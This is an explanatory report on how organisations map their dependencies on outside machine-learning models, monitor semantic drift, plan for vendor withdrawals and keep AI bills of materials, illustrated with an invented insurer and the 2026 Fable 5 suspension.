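# Mapping AI dependencies and monitoring semantic drift in organisations that use machine-learning systems

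## How organisations use machine-learning systems run by others

Mapping AI dependencies and monitoring semantic drift are the central tasks of a security practice for organisations that rely on machine-learning models that other companies own, change and can withdraw. A business activity has an AI dependency if losing an AI component, or a change in the component's behaviour, would stop the activity or change its results. Semantic drift is a lasting change in what a deployed system's outputs mean or lead to, for comparable inputs, beyond the system's normal variation. The practice also covers written plans for failure and the skill of the staff who work with the outputs.

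Financial firms now commonly rely on outside models. EIOPA (2026), the European Union's insurance and pensions authority, surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries and found that nearly two-thirds used generative AI (models that produce text, images or sound), though most were still at the proof-of-concept stage. The insurers relied heavily on third parties, either buying finished products or building on models that others had trained. In Britain, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) surveyed 196 financial firms. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that third parties supplied 39% of the AI systems that firms reported and 53% of those in the "high-materiality" class. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the figures describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector.

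### An invented insurer

In this invented example, an insurer receives 4,000 claim emails a day. An assistant built on a large language model labels each email "pay", "investigate" or "refuse". On an ordinary day, it labels about 2,800 emails "pay", 800 "investigate" and 400 "refuse". A claims handler confirms or changes each label before the insurer pays a claim or sends a refusal. The insurer wrote the assistant's instructions and the software around it, but an outside provider owns and runs the model.

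The insurer has two other AI systems. The fraud scorer, a much smaller model trained on the insurer's own past claims, scores each claim from 0 to 100. The call summariser writes notes of telephone calls with customers. It came with a software package the insurer bought, and the insurer does not know which model the vendor uses.

### What surrounds the model

A model is a mathematical function whose numerical settings, called weights, are learned from data. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, distinguishes the model from the machine-learning system, which also includes the data pipelines, software, servers, applications and people that make the model useful. The model is often a small part of the system, and much of the operational risk lies in the other parts.

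A claim email passes through most of these parts. The insurer's software first assembles a request from the system prompt, the email and passages retrieved from the policy wording. The system prompt contains the standing instructions sent with every email, such as what the three labels mean and whether a missing receipt calls for investigation. The software sends the request to an endpoint, the network address for requests to a hosted model. The provider's serving software then routes the request to a machine that holds the model, applies safety filters and turns the model's calculations into text. The reply may be a label or a call to a tool, a function that the insurer's software makes available to the model. The assistant's only tool fetches the claim's fraud score. If the model calls it, the insurer's software looks up the score, sends it back in a further request, receives the label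 and places the email in a handler's queue.

A change to any of these parts can alter the label. A reworded sentence in the system prompt, a new edition of the policy documents or a retrained fraud scorer could move an email from "pay" to "investigate" even if the language model stays the same. Members of the AI Consortium, a British forum of regulators and firms, noted in the June *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) that most uses of generative AI combine several models and components, and that models can be updated independently. Engineers sometimes call what surrounds a model its harness, which Mondaq's *Frontier AI And Cyber Resilience* defines as the tools, workflows, controls, data and operating environments around the model.

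Naveed and colleagues divide such a system into five layers: data preparation, inference (the step from input to output), agent orchestration, serving infrastructure, and the business application that uses the result. A fault in one layer can cause symptoms in another. If the insurer's email software began to drop attachments, for example, the visible symptom would be a rise in "investigate" labels, and people would be likely to blame the model even though the fault was in the email software.

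### Retrieval and embeddings

The insurer's policy documents run to thousands of pages, so its software has to pick a few relevant passages for each email. A keyword search would miss the clause on "escape of water" when a customer writes about a burst pipe. Retrieval systems avoid this problem by using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together.

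In a simplified embedding with two numbers per text, "burst pipe" might be (0.9, 0.1), "escape of water" (0.8, 0.2) and "stolen bicycle" (0.1, 0.9). The straight-line distance from "burst pipe" is about 0.14 to "escape of water" and about 1.13 to "stolen bicycle". Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, few of which can be interpreted on their own, and systems compare texts by the distance between their embeddings. Google offers embedding models for semantic search, text classification and retrieval. Organisations can also monitor a system by using embedding distances to compare this month's outputs with last month's.

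A separate model produces the embeddings, so a retrieval system contains at least two models. Embeddings from different models are generally not comparable, so an insurer that replaced its embedding model would have to process every policy passage again. Naveed and colleagues also report that retrieval and generation need to be measured separately. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a poor answer came from a missing passage or from a model that misread the right one.

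### Aliases and pinned versions

Every request names a model, using either an alias, which the provider can point at new versions, or a pinned version, which the provider promises not to change. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists new models behind the alias "chat-latest" on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. Code that used the alias needed no edits on those dates, which is convenient but also risky. OpenAI recommends other models for production use. Google changes the model behind its "latest" aliases with each release, after two weeks' notice by email.

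The form of a model's name is a poor guide to whether it is an alias or a pinned version. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* describes "claude-sonnet-4-5" as an alias for the most recent dated version of that model, but "claude-sonnet-4-6" as a pinned version.

OpenAI wrote on its blog in 2023 that most measures improve with a new release but performance on some tasks may get worse, which is why a customer might want to pin a model version (quoted in a thread on its developer forum, *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*). The insurer needs the model only for sorting claims, so an average gain across many other tasks doesn't help if claim sorting gets worse.

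Providers differ in how firmly they commit to keeping a pinned model version the same. Google writes that its stable models "usually don't change". Anthropic commits not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing model name, but says that the serving infrastructure, including the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic, can change and that this occasionally causes minor differences in behaviour. Differences can also be larger. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding fault that had degraded both models' understanding of images, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. An insurer using either model to read photographs of damage could have seen its results shift that day even though the model name had not changed.

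Pinned versions also expire. OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets minimum notice at six months for generally available models and three months for specialised variants. Preview models may be retired with as little as two weeks' notice, and safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. Anthropic announced on 30 September, in its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), that the dated version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on 30 November. Pinning therefore mostly postpones a change and gives it a date. Financial firms seem to find these dates uncomfortable. The *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February record members discussing how little control they have over vendors' updates, which often come at short notice.

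### Sampling and temperature

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For each position it computes a score for every possible next token. The serving software converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random according to them, a step known as sampling. Temperature is the setting that controls how strongly the draw favours the high scores. With z_i as the score of token i and T as the temperature, the probability of that token is

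p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

As a simplification, suppose that each of the insurer's labels is a single token and that the model scores one email 2 for "pay", 1 for "investigate" and 0 for "refuse". At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5, they are about 87%, 12% and 2%. As the temperature approaches zero, the model chooses "pay" almost every time.

A system can respond to the same email with "pay" in the morning and "investigate" in the afternoon, even if nobody has changed the system. This run-to-run variation is normal. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, describes AI outputs as typically non-deterministic. A low temperature setting reduces the variation but may not remove it, because small numerical differences in how servers process requests can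 change the output when two answers are almost equally likely.

Customers can no longer lower the temperature on several recent models. OpenAI accepts no custom temperature on GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic returns an error for any non-default value on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers' models, ignores the setting for Claude Sonnet 5, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. A customer who had relied on a low temperature to keep labels steady would lose that control there without seeing an error.

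### Agents

An agent is a system in which a model chooses its own next steps, calling tools and acting on the results until it judges the task finished. Agents are harder to monitor because the final answer can hide problems in the steps that led to it. Naveed and colleagues' examples include loops, needless tool calls and unsafe actions that still produce a correct answer. Agents' errors can also have more serious consequences. The consultancy Control Risks distinguishes systems that summarise documents from those that update records or trigger workflows, and treats using the latter as delegating authority.

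Legal 500 reports that 80% of the firms that completed the British survey had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. According to Lewis Silkin, 2% of respondents had broadly autonomous agents. The insurer's claims assistant is among the more restricted agents, as it can look up a fraud score but cannot make payments.

### Why a healthy service can give wrong answers

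Operations teams have long monitored hosted services with a few standard measures. Uptime is the share of time the service responds, latency is how long a response takes, and error codes show which requests failed. Teams can use these measures to detect an outage within minutes, but can learn almost nothing from them about whether an answer is right.

Suppose the provider updates its serving software overnight, and from the next morning the model labels 200 emails a day "refuse" that it would previously have labelled "investigate". Refusals rise from 400 to 600 a day, but the dashboard shows no problem because all 4,000 requests succeed, responses arrive as fast as before, and each contains a valid label. Conventional software also fails silently, but with a language model this is routine, because a wrong label looks just like a right one and the truth about a claim may take weeks to emerge,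 or never emerge. Leach (2026), in *How AI is Reshaping Enterprise Resiliency*, written for the industry body Cloud Security Alliance with contributions from the vendor Rubrik, observes that such failures may come to light only through an audit, a customer complaint or a regulator's inquiry.

Rao and colleagues therefore separate operational monitoring, which checks whether a system maintains consistent service, from functionality monitoring, which checks whether it still works as intended. Their other categories include security and human factors. The insurer also needs operational monitoring, because its emails go unsorted when the service is down.

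### The four parts of the practice

An AI inventory is an organisation's record of its AI components, their suppliers and owners, and the activities that rely on them. Organisations use it to decide what to monitor and whom to alert. Few firms seem to have a good one. IBM's *The calculus of AI sovereignty* reports a survey of 1,000 executives in which only 9% claimed an excellent understanding of their AI dependencies, though IBM sells services in this market and has an interest in the finding.

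Drift monitoring compares a system's current outputs with a baseline recorded in an earlier period. When a change is confirmed, the organisation turns to the third part, the failure playbook, a written plan that sets out what triggers a response, who acts, what replaces the component and when it may return. The replacement is often people doing the work by hand, so the playbook depends on the fourth part, staff fluency, which is employees' ability to use AI outputs, notice wrong ones and act on what they notice. Employees who spot odd refusals also give the monitoring team evidence that no automatic measure supplies, and their reports can reveal a component that the inventory missed.

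In outline, these practices all come from older fields. Inventories come from asset management. Drift monitoring borrows from statistical process control, which factories use to tell a real change in a production line from ordinary variation. Rao and colleagues also trace drift monitoring through DevOps, a movement to join software development with operations that was taking shape by 2008, and its later machine-learning counterpart, MLOps. Playbooks belong to business continuity, for which Leach cites the international standard ISO 22301. Staff fluency belongs to human factors, the study of how people work with machines.

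Few publications cover all four together. Leach comes close, combining a bill of materials for AI systems with drift monitoring, tested fallbacks and exercises, but has little on the skill of the people reviewing outputs. The FCA's examples of good practice, published in October 2026, are about as broad. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* lists continuing monitoring, clear escalation routes and trained oversight among them, and The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) adds fallback options and knowledge of supplier concentration. Whether security teams should run such a programme is disputed. After three workshops and a review of 87 papers, Rao and colleagues describe common terminology for monitoring deployed AI as still at an early stage.

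## What an AI dependency is

The definition of an AI dependency gives people compiling an inventory a rule for what belongs in it. An analyst picks an activity, such as deciding claims, and asks of each component what would stop or change if that component stopped or changed.

Using a component is not enough to create a dependency. A manager at the insurer asks a chatbot for slide titles every week, but if the chatbot closed, the manager would write them alone and no customer would notice. Frequency of use is also a poor guide to dependency. Staff may find it harder to do without a model they use once a year to prepare a return for the regulator than one they use every hour.

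Dependencies differ in strength, and a weak one can become strong as an interruption goes on. Suppose a claims handler needs two more minutes per email when the claims assistant supplies no label. At 4,000 emails a day, this adds about 133 hours of work daily, or a full day's work for 18 people. The insurer could let emails wait for a morning. After a week without the assistant or extra staff, it might have a backlog of up to 28,000 emails.

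### Direct, embedded, indirect and shared dependencies

A dependency is direct when the organisation itself sends work to the component, as the insurer does with its claims assistant. It is embedded when the component sits inside software that the organisation bought, such as the insurer's call summariser. On 30 July 2026, users of GitHub's coding assistant Copilot had trouble reaching the model Claude Fable 5. GitHub's *Copilot model Claude Fable 5 experiencing elevated errors* (2026) attributes this to an "upstream model provider". Many Copilot customers would have had no contract with that provider for the service.

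An indirect dependency runs through a supplier's supplier. Suppose the insurer hires a firm of loss adjusters to inspect damaged homes, and the firm uses a model to turn inspectors' notes into reports. The insurer never uses that model itself, but its claims payments depend on the reports. The boundary between indirect and embedded dependencies is blurred, because the company that runs the model inside the call summariser is also a supplier's supplier. In practice, they differ because the insurer can see the call summariser and switch it off, but may never learn how the loss adjusters write their reports.

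A dependency is shared when several activities or suppliers rely on the same component. If the unknown model inside the insurer's call summariser also sorts the claim emails, a failure in that model would affect both.

### Availability, behaviour and permission

An activity can depend on a component's availability (it responds when needed) and its behaviour (its outputs stay fit for the purpose). It can also depend on continued permission from whoever has the power to forbid the use, which may be the provider, a government or one of the organisation's own customers.

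A loss of permission can look like an outage, because requests fail in both cases. Engineers can repair an outage, but an organisation that loses permission regains access only when somebody changes a decision, even though the servers may be working. One customer can also lose permission while everyone else keeps it.

The table applies these distinctions to the insurer.

| Component | Kind of dependency | If it stopped | If it behaved differently | Who could forbid its use |
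|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims assistant | Direct | Handlers would sort emails by hand | Some claims would probably end differently | The model provider or a government |
| Fraud scorer | Direct, on the insurer's own model | The assistant would label emails without a score | More or fewer emails would get the label "investigate" | The insurer's regulator |
| Call summariser | Embedded | Staff would write their own notes | Notes might omit facts that handlers need later | The software vendor, its model provider or a government |
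| Loss adjusters' report tool | Indirect | Reports would arrive late | Damage estimates might shift | The adjusters' supplier or a government |

### Hard cases

Staff sometimes use tools that their organisation has not approved. Suppose six handlers at the insurer paste foreign-language claim emails into a free chatbot, using personal accounts, and copy the translations into the claim files. If the chatbot closed, or the insurer banned it, those claims would stall. If the chatbot began to translate "stolen" as "lost", some customers would get the wrong decision. The insurer therefore has a dependency, even though it never bought the tool and may not know about it. Lack of approval makes the dependency riskier, since the insurer has no contract and nobody will warn it of changes.

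A model that only writes drafts is a harder case. Suppose a tool drafts the insurer's refusal letters, and handlers used to rewrite them but now send nearly all of them unchanged. Handlers could still write letters if the tool stopped, so the dependence on availability is weak. But if the tool began to leave out the paragraph on the customer's right to complain, the letters would go out without it, so the dependence on behaviour is strong. That dependence grew without any purchase or change of software. Editing rates alone are not enough to tell whether this has happened, because handlers may leave drafts unchanged when they are good. Whether handlers correct the drafts that are wrong is better evidence.

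If the insurer buys a second claim-sorting product as a reserve, but both vendors rent the same model from the same provider, a single outage or government order could disable both products. The products' behaviour would still be partly independent, because each vendor writes its own instructions and may use a different version of the model.

Different companies can also share a dependency. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes algorithmic monoculture, in which competing firms use a common underlying model and so make correlated errors. A person who applies to several such firms may in effect get only one try. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms picked a language model at random to rank applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with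 the 0.3% expected if the rankings had been independent. Part of that gap may be legitimate, since models can also correctly agree that an applicant is unsuitable. An insurance customer could face the same problem if every insurer's model misread the same kind of claim history.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, a government order removed two widely publicised Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from the market for nearly three weeks. Anthropic had released both on 9 June, and they shared one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

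On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, whether in the United States or abroad, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. The company understood the concern to be a reported way around Fable 5's safeguards, and disagreed that this finding justified a recall. It disabled both models for all customers because, as it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

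The order affected many organisations through embedded dependencies. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 across all Copilot products the same day. GitLab, another software-development platform, opened an incident on 13 June after users who selected Fable 5 in its chat got errors. According to GitLab's *Duo* (2026), users could avoid the errors by manually choosing another model, and GitLab eventually fixed the problem by removing Fable 5 from the product.

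Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that on 14 June more than a hundred cybersecurity and technology executives asked the government to lift the ban. On 26 June, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the permission covered those organisations' foreign employees, but controls remained for everyone else. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 on its own platforms on 1 July. Customers who used the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services had to wait longer.

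Fable 5 also behaved differently when it returned. Anthropic had added a classifier, a smaller model that screens requests, and acknowledged that it would flag harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Flagged requests went to Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an AI newsletter account, reports that some users complained of restricted coding and blocked answers to basic biology questions. The software vendor Cosmic told customers in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* that agents it had automatically moved to Opus 4.8 would stay there until someone switched them back. A customer who recorded the incident only as an outage could therefore have missed a lasting change in outputs.

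The suspension was a fairly mild test of dependency. The public had had Fable 5 for only three days, and few organisations can have built much on it in that time. A capable model from the same company was also still running. The complaints Bloomberg Government collected were mostly about frustration and lost time for security experiments, with little about halted operations. Suddenly losing a model that customers had used for a year would probably do more damage.

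*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises affected companies to review model names, aliases, routing logic, fallback behaviour and vendors' documentation for anything that still points to the suspended models, in both testing and live systems. Each of these can hide a dependency. An alias may lead to a suspended model whose name appears nowhere in the customer's code. Routing logic, the rules by which software chooses a model for each request, may send only a few unusual requests to a suspended model. If the insurer had named Fable 5 as the reserve for its claims assistant, nothing would have failed on 12 June, but the assistant would have had no reserve.

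The firm also warned that switching models does not remove the need for review. A company may have promised its customers that their data would go only to certain suppliers, or its regulator may expect tests before a new model makes decisions. The lawyers recommended recording when access to the old model ended and which model replaced it.

### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon led to some users losing permission to use its models while others could still use them. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 3 March 2026, the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply-chain risk. It then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and prohibited contractors from using them on Pentagon work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit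 Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

The designation rested on two laws. In August, a federal court in California set aside the designation under one of them. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other by two votes to one. That ruling does not bar Anthropic from the federal government as a whole (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The request was still pending two days later, when Morse judged a rehearing likely (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

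It is hard for contractors to tell how far the ban extends along the supply chain. It covers products that they use "as part of the performance of" a contract, but National Law Review finds no clear answer on whether that includes an accounting tool built on Claude, or Claude inside a program that the whole company uses. Some contractors may remove all of Anthropic's products to be safe, but they must first find the embedded ones.

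### What executives report about their dependencies

The most cited figures on AI dependency come from the survey of 1,000 senior executives that IBM ran with the research firm Oxford Economics between February and April 2026, before the suspension. The executives worked in 16 countries or regions and 17 industries, mainly for large companies. Of these executives, 71% said that switching their primary AI vendor or model would be difficult, and 81% said that a seven-day outage at their primary vendor would have a severe or critical impact.

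IDM's *AI Vendor Lock-In Now a Business Continuity Risk*, a trade magazine article, adds a third figure, that 91% of respondents do not fully understand their AI dependencies. IBM's own report says that 9% claimed an "excellent" understanding, so the 91% is everyone who chose a lower rating and could include many who called their understanding good. IBM does not publish the questionnaire or the full set of answers, so readers cannot tell how many rated their understanding poor, or how the question about outages defined a "severe" impact. IBM takes "severe" to mean that an outage would effectively halt the business, which may be stronger than what respondents meant.

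All these answers are self-assessments, and most concern events that respondents had only imagined. 29% thought switching would be easy, but only 9% claimed an excellent understanding of their dependencies, so at least 20% expected an easy switch without claiming that understanding. Some of them may be wrong. Experience is better evidence than prediction, and 75% of those who had switched vendors in the past two years, or had tried to, called the process difficult. They cited problems in moving data, testing the new model, meeting compliance requirements and untangling technical ties.

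Respondents ranked price rises, changed terms of use and withdrawn models as the most frequent unexpected changes of the past two years. Declining quality ranked lower, perhaps because it happens less often, or because it is harder to notice than a price rise, which appears on an invoice.

IBM's report advertises its product Sovereign Core to organisations that want more control over their AI systems. IBM also claims that organisations with the most control protect 55% more operating profit from AI disruption. IBM calculated that figure from the downtime losses that organisations would expect to avoid, and did not compare their actual profits. The survey is reasonable evidence that executives worry about switching, but weak evidence of how much a disruption would cost.

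### Whether several suppliers reduce the risk

Concentration is the extent to which an organisation's activities rely on one component or supplier. Substitutability is how easily another could replace it. A common recommendation is to reduce concentration by buying from several suppliers. In IBM's survey, 73% of respondents described a strategy of using two or more vendors. However, deliberately reducing risk ranked last in IBM's analysis of why organisations had several. According to IDM, the usual reasons were separate decisions by business units, geographical needs and old systems. An organisation can therefore have four suppliers and no substitute for any of them if each serves a different activity.

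Whether a second supplier helps depends on what fails. In June 2026, a customer who lost Fable 5 could move to Opus 4.8 without leaving Anthropic, but a contractor under the Pentagon's designation needed another company's model. That company may be subject to the same government. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. The request delayed a wider launch without taking a model away from existing customers, but it shows that two American suppliers can face the same risk of government restrictions.

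Different companies' models also tend to make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. After adjustment for accuracy and other features, being from the same company raised agreement by only 2 percentage points in the first set and 7 in the second. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even across companies, so a buyer who picks the two best models may get two that make many of the same mistakes.

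Models may share more errors than random picking would predict because some wrong answers tempt almost everyone. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this by using other models' answers to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, they still found more shared errors than chance would produce. They also measured how far the models' writing shared patterns that compression software could exploit. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared errors averaged 0.167 for pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.086 for those with the least similar patterns. Shared errors barely varied with how similar the models' answers were in meaning, averaging 0.141 and 0.139. The link with writing patterns is modest, but it suggests that some pairs of models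 fail more independently than others and that knowing who supplies them does little to identify those pairs.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports more dramatic figures, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. These figures deserve less weight because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Even models with no shared flaws would therefore have correlated errors on this measure.

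Shared errors matter most when one model checks another. Suppose the insurer's assistant mislabels 5% of emails, or 200 a day, and a second model with the same error rate also labels every email. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 10 emails a day, and disagreement between them would expose at least 190 of the assistant's 200 mistakes. If the second model were wrong on 40% of the emails the assistant gets wrong, disagreement could expose as few as 120. Similarity is partly an advantage in a replacement, because a reserve model that labels emails much as the old one did will disrupt the insurer's work less, even if it repeats some of the old mistakes.

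A reserve also has to work on the day it is needed, which costs money even in years when nothing fails. IBM quotes Anil Pradeep Kumara, head of AI and data at Sri Lanka Telecom, which built a gateway so that it can change models with little effect on its applications. A gateway is a layer of software between the applications and the models. It handles the connection to a new model, but staff must still test whether the new model gives acceptable answers. If the insurer revises its assistant's instructions every month, a reserve model adds twelve rounds of testing a year, plus another whenever the reserve itself changes version.

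In IBM's survey, 72% of executives said they would accept 20% higher costs to keep several vendors if it gave them more strategic freedom, though their answers don't commit them to doing so. IBM recommends paying for alternatives only where an activity is critical enough, or switching hard enough, to justify the expense. By that reasoning, the insurer might keep a tested backup for its claims assistant but not for its call summariser, since staff can write their own notes.

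## Building and maintaining an inventory of AI components

An organisation can keep a fallback only for the components it knows it has. It can record them in an AI bill of materials and an AI inventory, which people often confuse. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets, software and services inside one AI system. Some publications call it an SBOM for AI, after the software bill of materials (SBOM) that developers write for ordinary programs. An AI inventory covers the whole organisation and links each component to the work that relies on it and to its fallback.

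The bill of materials for the insurer's claims assistant would list the language model, the embedding model, the retrieval software and the fraud scorer. The inventory entry would record that the assistant sorts 4,000 claim emails a day, that the head of claims is responsible for it and that handlers can sort emails by hand if it fails. If someone finds a security flaw in the retrieval software, the insurer can search its bills of materials for the systems that contain that software, then use the inventory to see which work is at risk and whom to call.

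Software developers took the idea of a bill of materials from manufacturing, and security failures have since led more organisations to adopt it. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026) gives the example of Log4Shell, a vulnerability discovered in December 2021 that was hidden in more than 10 million software projects. Many organisations could not tell whether they had it. In its 2026 guidance on software bills of materials (SBOMs), the US cybersecurity agency CISA writes that organisations that have SBOMs can respond to a new vulnerability significantly faster, but it gives no measurements.

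### The G7's minimum elements

In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published *SBOM for AI: Minimum Elements*, a list of 50 elements, grouped into seven clusters, that a bill of materials for an AI system should contain. Italy's and Germany's cybersecurity agencies, ACN and BSI, led the work. The agencies of the other five G7 countries issued the list with them, in collaboration with the EU Commission. The table shows how the insurer might complete each cluster for its claims assistant, whose language model it can use but not inspect.

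| Cluster | What it covers | What the insurer can fill in | What would probably read "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata (10 elements) | Who wrote the bill, when and with which tool | Everything | Nothing |
| System (9) | Components, data flows and intended use of the whole system | Nearly everything, since the insurer built the system | Uses of the emails that the provider does not document |
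| Models (13) | Each model's identity, origin, training and licence | Name, producer, terms of use, types of input and output | Hash of the weights, and often the model's size and design |
| Datasets (10) | Data used to train and test the models | Its own test emails, and the past claims behind the fraud scorer | Most of the language model's training data |
| Infrastructure (2) | Software and hardware that run the system | Its own servers and software libraries | The provider's serving software and chips |
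| Security (4) | Controls, certifications and known vulnerabilities | Its own controls, and certifications the provider publishes | Controls the provider keeps private |
| Performance indicators (2) | Security test results, and measures such as uptime | Uptime and latency | Security tests the provider has not published |

A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different hash. If the insurer had the model's weights, it could compare hashes each month to learn whether the provider had changed them. It cannot calculate a hash for a file that stays on the provider's servers, so under the G7 guidelines it should write "unknown". Even a hash published by the provider would be of limited use, because the insurer could not check that it matched the model answering its requests.

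The guidelines give the same instruction for a missing version number. The insurer would have to follow that instruction if it called the model by an alias and the provider did not disclose which version the alias pointed to.

CISA's guidance, which covers all software including AI, distinguishes information that the bill's author does not know from information that the author is withholding. The insurer would mark the hash as unknown. A provider that left the hash out of its own bill would have to state that it was withholding it. Buyers can then press suppliers for withheld information without wasting effort on information that nobody recorded.

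The G7 agencies considered adding an element for a system's autonomy, meaning how far it can decide and act by itself. They left it out, noting that countries may address autonomy differently, including through safety requirements. If the insurer let its assistant make payments, the bill would list the new payment tool but have no separate element for whether a handler still had to approve each payment. The insurer would need to record that in its inventory.

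The elements are voluntary, and the French agency ANSSI expects them to change as AI develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026). The G7 agencies also write that an SBOM is not sufficient by itself. To improve security, organisations have to connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners and to suppliers' advisories about new flaws.

In *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) support AI bills of materials but doubt that the G7's list can serve as a minimum. They object that the list is explicitly optional and that elements such as "security controls" are too open-ended for suppliers to complete consistently. Their own shorter starting list concentrates on the identity, integrity, licence and origin of each model and dataset. They acknowledge that many suppliers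 of the most widely used models treat training data as a trade secret, but they would keep the training-data fields and mark the gaps, hoping that this and pressure from buyers will make disclosure more normal.

They also warn that a bill of materials cannot fully capture how a system behaves at a given moment. If an update to the provider's serving software made the assistant refuse more requests, the insurer's bill of materials for it could stay the same.

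### CycloneDX and SPDX

The G7 guidelines list what to record but leave the choice of file format open. CISA names two widely used formats, CycloneDX and SPDX. CycloneDX, from the software-security foundation OWASP, gained fields for models and datasets in June 2023. Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) defines CycloneDX version 1.7. SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, gained AI and dataset sections in version 3.0 in April 2024. ISO (2026), the international standards body, has that version in draft.

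*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) reports that organisations often prefer SPDX for tracking licences and origins, and CycloneDX for managing vulnerabilities and automating checks. CISA advises organisations to accept any widely used format, so an insurer that receives bills of materials from several vendors will probably need tools that read both.

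OWASP's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* includes an example CycloneDX entry for Qwen-7B, a model whose weights anyone can download. The entry lists Alibaba Cloud as the manufacturer and Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, as the supplier. Its version field contains the code that identifies one exact state of the model's files on Hugging Face, so a reader can download and inspect those files. A customer of a closed model can identify it only by the name in the provider's documentation.

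Rajbahadur and colleagues helped write the AI part of SPDX. Their working group considered 103 candidate fields and adopted 36. Practitioners they interviewed also wanted fields for a system's configuration and deployment, but the group had postponed these to a later version because they were hard to capture. The omission matters to customers of hosted models because the same model can give different answers when its system prompt or temperature changes.

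A team at one large software company tested how far it could automate bills of materials for models made by others. Web scraping and automated queries filled 40% of the fields. A company that wanted complete bills of materials would have to fill the other 60% by other means, and some of that information might not be public.

### How complete generated bills are

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face Models*, measured how much of an AI bill of materials a program can fill in from a model's public page. They collected records of 2,942,466 models and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. They ran an OWASP tool on each of these models to write a CycloneDX bill and score its completeness out of 100.

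The mean score was 54.31, and no bill scored above 68.7. The weakest category was the model card, which describes a model's purpose, training, test results and limitations.

| Category | Points available | Average completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% |
| Metadata, such as purpose and supplier | 20 | 40% |
| Basic facts about the model, such as name and licence | 20 | 81.75% |
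| Model card | 30 | 19.51% |
| Links to outside sources | 10 | 68.02% |

These averages would earn about 57 points. The tool also deducts points when important fields are missing, which explains why the mean is lower.

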